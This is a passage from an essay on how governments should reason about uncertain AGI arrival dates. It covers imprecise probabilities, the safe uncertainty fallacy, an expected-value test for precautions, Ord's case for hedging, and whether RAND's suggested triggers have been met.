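The result is often a range, such as "between 20% and 80%". Chandler notes that such models have spread from philosophy into statistics, engineering and economics. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who supports them, wrote in 1985 that a person may think very clearly and still decline to give a number. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he says that the evidence may make any definite number "unwarranted and arbitrary".

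Davidson's tenfold range of first-year chances, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, fits this approach well. After seventy years of failure, the range runs from 1 in 1,070 to 1 in 170, which is still sixfold. The evidence since 1956 has therefore narrowed it only a little.

The main drawback of using a range comes when the person has to choose. Suppose someone's range for AGI by 2035 is 20% to 80%, and they are offered two bets. The first pays $15 if AGI arrives by then and costs $10 if it doesn't. The second pays $15 if AGI doesn't arrive by then and costs $10 if it does. Across the range, the expected value of each bet runs from a loss of $5 to a gain of $10, so they may reasonably refuse each one. But accepting both would have guaranteed a profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one, because the first is favorable above 40% and the second below 60%.

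The philosopher Adam Elga argued against imprecise probabilities with a pair of bets like these. A defender can reply that a sensible person would consider the two bets together and see the certain profit. Governments often can't do that, because their choices come years apart. A cabinet might reject a quick safety programme because AGI could be decades away, and later reject a twenty-year research programme because AGI could come too soon for it to help. Each decision would be defensible on its own, but together they would leave the country unprepared whether AGI came early or late.

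Seamus Bradley defends imprecise probabilities in a thesis on scientific uncertainty, but he reaches largely negative conclusions when he applies them to climate decisions, finding that choosing under such severe uncertainty is inevitably difficult. Someone using a range must also justify its endpoints, for example why one is 20% rather than 10%. This is easier than justifying a single number, but it is the same kind of task.

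### What the scored forecasts leave standing

The milestone forecasts for 2025 and 2026 show that probabilities about AI progress can be tested. Forecasters gave figures for FrontierMath, time horizons and revenue, and within about eighteen months everyone could see how wrong they were. The tests do have flaws. Sarma and colleagues point out that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. But AI has also solved previously open mathematical problems, and nobody could have leaked those answers.

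Many of these forecasts were poor, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case in a way they did not emphasise. Forecasters now have a track record, and for most of them it isn't good enough to make a sceptic defer to them. The complaint about definitions still applies to predictions without criteria, such as "AGI 2027", but much less to a question like LEAP's, which specifies occupations, tasks and costs.

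The objection still holds for the step from milestones to AGI. In 2024 someone could have predicted every test score correctly and still not known how far those scores were from ordinary work, a gap Naam estimates at more than a hundredfold. Sarma and colleagues likewise rate trends in compute as a highly robust signal and specific AGI dates as a weak one.

Forecasts by LEAP's experts in mid-2026 implied roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now give at least a 35% chance of a broadly similar system before 2028. No milestone scored so far would force either group to accept the other's figure. A government that wanted a probability no reasonable citizen could reject would have to use a range wide enough to include both figures.

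## How much concern an unknown date warrants

A government that accepts a wide range of probabilities for AGI still has to decide what to do. Some people who agree that nobody knows the date conclude that it is too early to worry, while others conclude that everyone should already be preparing. They disagree mostly about how bad AGI would be and which precautions would work.

### Mars and the asteroid

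In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He acknowledged that killer robots might exist in the far future. His comparison works only if we know that dangerous AI is far away. Having no idea when it will come isn't a reason to put the problem off.

Stuart Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would call it too soon to worry, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take to find a way to stop it. He also thought Ng had chosen the wrong Mars analogy. Companies are already putting enormous resources into more capable AI, which Russell considered more like planning to move everyone to Mars without asking what they will breathe there.

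The asteroid analogy shows that a distant date is not enough reason to wait, since preparations might take longer than the time left. But Russell's astronomers know that the asteroid will hit and that the impact would be a disaster. It isn't settled whether AGI will arrive or whether it would be a disaster, so the analogy will mainly persuade people who already think AGI would be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is one of them, wants people to start preparing now because he doesn't expect a later warning that is widely agreed on.

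Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the same uncertainty to argue against drastic restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend making society more resilient, or better able to withstand and recover from harm. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, are useful whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2080. They worry that limiting who may build powerful models would concentrate the technology in a few hands and make things worse if AI turns out to be fairly ordinary. But resilience depends on people having time to notice new harms and adapt to them. Relying on it instead of restrictions therefore gives less protection if AGI arrives suddenly and early, but does less harm if AGI comes late.

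### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander calls the step from "we cannot know" to "it will be fine" the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he wrote that people had reasoned this way about AI timelines for years. Then GPT-4, which he thought sort of qualified as an AGI, came out decades before most people had expected one.

He was replying to Tyler Cowen's *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). Cowen pointed out that when printing and fossil fuels were new, nobody had any real idea what they would lead to. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, under which every specific scenario, including human extinction, is pretty unlikely. He also thought that arguing about the future makes people too pessimistic, because destruction is much easier to describe than a new society that works.

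Alexander asked readers to imagine astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. Nobody could predict what would happen, but that wouldn't lead anyone to conclude that the ship was safe. He then considered two stronger versions of Cowen's argument. The first was that the base rate is reassuring, since no major invention has ever killed everyone. Alexander objected that, by his count, a more intelligent species has replaced the ancestor it came from about a dozen times, which gives a base rate close to 100%. The second was that extinction has a 1% chance because it is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. He objected that, by the same reasoning, the estimated danger from the starship would fall whenever someone thought of another harmless reason for its visit.

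These replies show that we can't infer safety from ignorance. Alexander is less convincing when he says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. A person with no idea when AGI will arrive would then give 50% each to 2027, 2028 and 2029, which adds up to 150%. Ignorance alone isn't enough to set a probability, and Alexander's own estimate of a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction came from thinking about the question a lot.

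His reply also leaves out the stronger half of Cowen's essay, where Cowen does more than say that everything will be fine. Cowen thinks the unusually stable world that most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so halting AI would not preserve it. He sees a choice between an unstable future with the benefits of AI, including help against other catastrophes, and one without them. He also supports research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

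However, even if every option is risky, some may be much riskier than others, and comparing them requires the kind of forecast that Cowen says nobody can make. He makes such forecasts himself, since he expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably and thinks that waiting would give China an advantage.

### A test for acting

A simple rule helps to locate these disagreements. Let $p$ be the chance that AGI arrives in some period, $L$ the loss to expect if it does, $r$ the share of that loss a precaution would prevent, and $c$ the cost of the precaution. Someone who cares only about expected costs should act if

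$$p\times r\times L>c.$$

If the precaution costs 1 and would reduce a loss of 100 by a tenth, it is worth taking once $p$ exceeds 10%, the same threshold as for the government with $1 billion to spend. A minister who is sure the chance is between 15% and 70% can act without narrowing it further.

$L$ includes an implicit estimate of how dangerous AGI would be, which is a separate question from when it will arrive. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 and has a 10% chance of happening if AGI arrives. The expected loss $L$ is then 100, as before. If the chance of catastrophe is one third instead, the same precaution is worth taking once the chance of AGI exceeds 3%. If it is 1%, the precaution is never worth taking, even if AGI is certain to arrive next year.

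So two people can have identical timelines and disagree completely about what to do. Someone who thinks AGI would be harmless has little reason to be alarmed when forecasts move earlier, and someone who is very worried can't defend that worry with only evidence that AGI is close. Alexander and Cowen were mostly arguing about the danger, but the fallacy Alexander described applies to dates too.

### When a big enough loss seems to justify anything

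The opposite mistake to the safe uncertainty fallacy is to think that any danger nobody can rule out justifies any precaution, however burdensome. The rule can encourage this mistake. If $L$ is a million instead of 100, the same precaution is justified whenever the chance of AGI exceeds 1 in 100,000, and a still larger loss would justify almost any precaution.

People often argue for planning around an early date because being unprepared would be worse than being overprepared. Sarma and colleagues warn in their RAND report that this argument, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. The downsides of precaution are also easy to underestimate. Rules that large companies can afford may shut out smaller rivals, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

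Counting those costs helps, but a large enough $L$ will still outweigh them. Examining $r$ is more useful, because a precaution can also make things worse. Cowen's worry about China is an example, since less careful developers might overtake careful ones that pause. If a measure is as likely to increase the loss by a tenth as to reduce it by a tenth, its expected benefit is zero, however large the loss is. A larger loss only makes it more important to know whether the measure would help or harm.

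People who want an expensive precaution therefore need evidence of danger and evidence that the precaution would work. Forecasts of AGI's arrival don't provide the second. Sarma and colleagues make a similar complaint about forecasts in general, that an official who learns an event has a 20% chance of happening learns very little about whether any particular action would change that chance.

### Decisions that survive a change of date

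The table applies the rule to three views of the next five years. The 5% is roughly what the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel might say, given their 20% by 2039. The 20% is Toby Ord's estimate for transformative AI. The 80% might suit someone near the upper end of the AI Futures Project's November forecasts. The costs and effects are invented, with a loss of 100 in every case.

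| Precaution | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Pays if $p$ exceeds | At 5% | At 20% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests of new models | 0.1 | 5% | 2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A large safety research programme | 1 | 10% | 10% | No | Yes | Yes |
| A two-year pause on the largest training runs | 15 | 50% | 30% | No | No | Yes |
| A worldwide ban on advanced chips | 60 | 50% | Never | No | No | No |

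Different numbers would change the answers, but cheap precautions that help in many situations will tend to remain worthwhile whatever the date. Sarma and colleagues recommend several that they think are worth having whether transformative AI comes in 2030, in 2050 or from a completely different technology. These include technical expertise inside government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination.

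Other policies depend on the date. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it isn't. Governments that wait still need to prepare, because expanding unemployment insurance and retraining programmes takes years. Sarma and colleagues want that groundwork in place before many people lose their jobs.

### Ord's case for planning across the whole range

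Ord's 80% interval for the arrival of AGI runs from three to 100 years, so he thinks people should plan for both early and late arrival. In his Forethought essay, he warns officials against picking whichever credible date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan only for a quiet year just because experts find that credible too. Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because he expects that only crude responses will be left by then.

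Ord recommends hedging against early arrival. The world is least prepared for an AGI that arrives in the next few years, so governments, universities and charities should put somewhat more effort into that possibility than its probability alone would suggest. Ord thinks they do too little. He suspects that people who work on AI safety may do too much, and that some have gone beyond hedging and are in effect betting on an early date.

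His advice for late arrival is less familiar. If transformative AI comes in 2035, other companies may lead the field and another party may run the United States. American export controls will have given China 13 years to build its own chip industry. Plans that depend on today's politicians and companies could be useless by then, while ideas that seem politically impossible now might be feasible. He therefore suggests spending less time on daily AI news and being less willing to compromise one's values to please whoever is in charge now.

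A late date also gives slow projects time to have an effect. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact. Since he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, a new book keeps about 80% of its value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI.

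Ord's successes come from years in which AGI did not arrive. They are good evidence that slow projects can achieve a lot, but we can't infer from them how often such projects will have enough time.

The November forecasts reduce that time. Ord's reasoning doesn't support adopting them outright, because he thinks people should give weight to many informed views. The table shows the effect of giving the November forecasts a one-third weight, using the 80% figure above. It compares a project that takes five years with one that produces benefits almost immediately, and assumes that work finished after transformative AI arrives is worthless.

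| View | Chance of transformative AI within five years | How many times better the slow project must be |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, early 2026 | 20% | 1.25 |
| Two thirds Ord, one third November forecasts | 40% | 1.7 |
| November forecasts alone | 80% | 5 |

Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. Many slow projects would therefore still be worth choosing under the mixed view, but few would be under the November forecasts alone. Those forecasts reduce the value of even a project due at the end of 2027 by between 35% and 65%, so some people should prefer work that pays off within months. The comparison is rough because the forecasters are predicting AI that matches top experts, while Ord is predicting AI that transforms the world.

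Some readers of Ord's essay thought most people should focus on early dates anyway. They argued that work aimed at an early arrival usually helps if AGI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival helps much less if AGI comes early. That is plausible for a technique that makes AI systems easier to monitor, but less so for a campaign built around one American president, the kind of work Ord had in mind when he described how different 2035 might be.

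### Have RAND's triggers gone off?

Defence planners work out what they would do in a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments treat forecasts of AGI the same way. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, an essay from July 2025, adds that officials could foresee many of the forces behind events such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine but mostly failed to plan for the hardest versions of them. Writing a plan takes very little work, so it passes the test above even when the chance of needing it is small.

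The RAND report also advises governments to choose triggers, which are observable events that should make them reconsider their assumptions. Its two examples are AI that can complete weeks-long software projects without human help and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind late dates.

When RAND published the software trigger, there was hardly any way to check it, because METR had so few long tasks. By November 2026 METR had added much longer ones, and GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If it succeeds half the time at that length, METR's usual formula implies that it would complete roughly 33% to 40% of two-week tasks. In that case, an AI can probably finish some two-week projects but can't do so reliably, and RAND's wording doesn't make clear whether the trigger requires reliability.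 At the recent rate of doubling, a model with even odds on two-week tasks would follow in about four months.

The research trigger is harder to judge because nobody has published a figure for the share of AI research that AI does. Lehane (2026) reported in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI's agents could do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, but that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". Both statements could be true whether the share is 20% or 70%.

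The share of a researcher's work that AI does can be roughly estimated from how much faster researchers work. If AI instantly did half of the work and the researcher did the rest at the usual speed, the researcher would get through twice as much. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put that figure into several economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could do. That would mean AI did just over half of the work at Anthropic. But Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion. The survey of OpenAI's researchers that Karthik Tadepalli used implied that they were about 1.3 times as fast, which would mean AI did only 23% of their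 work, though that figure leaves out the help they already got from an older model.

Both triggers have been met on a generous reading, but neither clearly has on a strict one. They only call for a reassessment, so being this close to meeting them seems reason enough to start one.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. They expect people to argue about what a threshold means when AI reaches it. That is a good reason to avoid automatic responses, but a trigger for reassessment still needs an agreed measurement and an official responsible for announcing that AI has reached the threshold, and RAND's examples have neither.

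The report also gives exact dates less weight than its own advice warrants. It says the difference between 2027 and 2030 has limited operational consequence, but elsewhere acknowledges that on the shortest timelines many of the preparations it recommends would not be ready. If a testing institute takes three years to build, that difference could determine whether it is ready in time.

### Whether better forecasts would change much

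Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) that better estimates of when AGI will arrive would be less useful than people hoped. Surveys and reports had already shown that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and he doubted that slightly better evidence would persuade the remaining sceptics. He also thought most of the necessary work, such as assessing risks more rigorously and getting competent people into government, was the same for any reasonable date. In his view, only extreme differences, such as one year versus a hundred, would change what people should do.

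Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues correctly and confidently predicted that AI would get much better at producing language and images. Knowing this in advance didn't help them prepare much. They still had to study each system once it existed, and some risks were impossible to anticipate.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think the danger is already close enough to justify one, and that another revision of the forecasts therefore shouldn't affect what they do. They also complain that people abandon good projects that would be most useful in 2029 and spend months looking for quicker ones that turn out to be worse. Their complaint is a fair warning against planning around a single date. But a pause has drawbacks, and as the table of precautions shows, whether it is justified can depend on the timeline.

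Brundage later changed his mind. He came to think that most policymakers won't act unless they see a situation as urgent, as the neglected warnings before Covid showed, so somebody has to explain credibly why it is. In December 2024 he wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that AI better than people in nearly every cognitive domain was almost certain within a few years, and he wanted comprehensive American regulation by the end of 2025. In September 2026 Lehane was still urging Congress to pass national safety requirements, so convincing one company's policy staff of the urgency has not been enough.

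His original argument has also weakened because it depended on setting aside the extremes, and credible forecasts now run from about a year to most of a century. People are now arguing about the differences he thought were large enough to matter.

### What publishing a date can do

Brundage recalls that around 2017, many people who worried about AI were reluctant to discuss short timelines in public because they feared speeding up progress or encouraging a race. Sarma and colleagues describe how an early forecast attracts money and talent, which may bring AGI closer, while a late one can discourage investment.

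Their main example is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. The chip industry then built its technology roadmaps around it. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. But chip makers knew what they had to produce and roughly when. A date for AGI gives a company a deadline but no description of what to build, so the effect is probably weaker. The leading AI companies also measure their progress internally and are unlikely to learn much from an outsider's forecast. Governments and investors might learn more, and they could respond by joining the race.

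A published forecast can also make AGI arrive later than predicted, if it frightens a government into restricting development. Shared dates can help safety researchers and regulators coordinate too, so it isn't obvious whether publishing them speeds up a race overall.

The risk to forecasters' credibility is clearer. Ord expects some people to dismiss the *AI 2027* scenario when 2027 ends, because so many news reports presented it as a firm prediction. He would rather forecasters gave full probability distributions. But according to Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy*, policy organisations usually hedge their warnings carefully, and the hedges disappear in short meetings and news coverage. Some officials came to see the danger from AI-designed pathogens as much more urgent than the evidence eventually supported. Such warnings could make officials slower to believe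 better-founded ones later.

Keeping forecasts private would avoid some of this embarrassment. But AI companies would then have the best estimates of when AGI might arrive, while the officials who are supposed to regulate them would have very little information to plan with.
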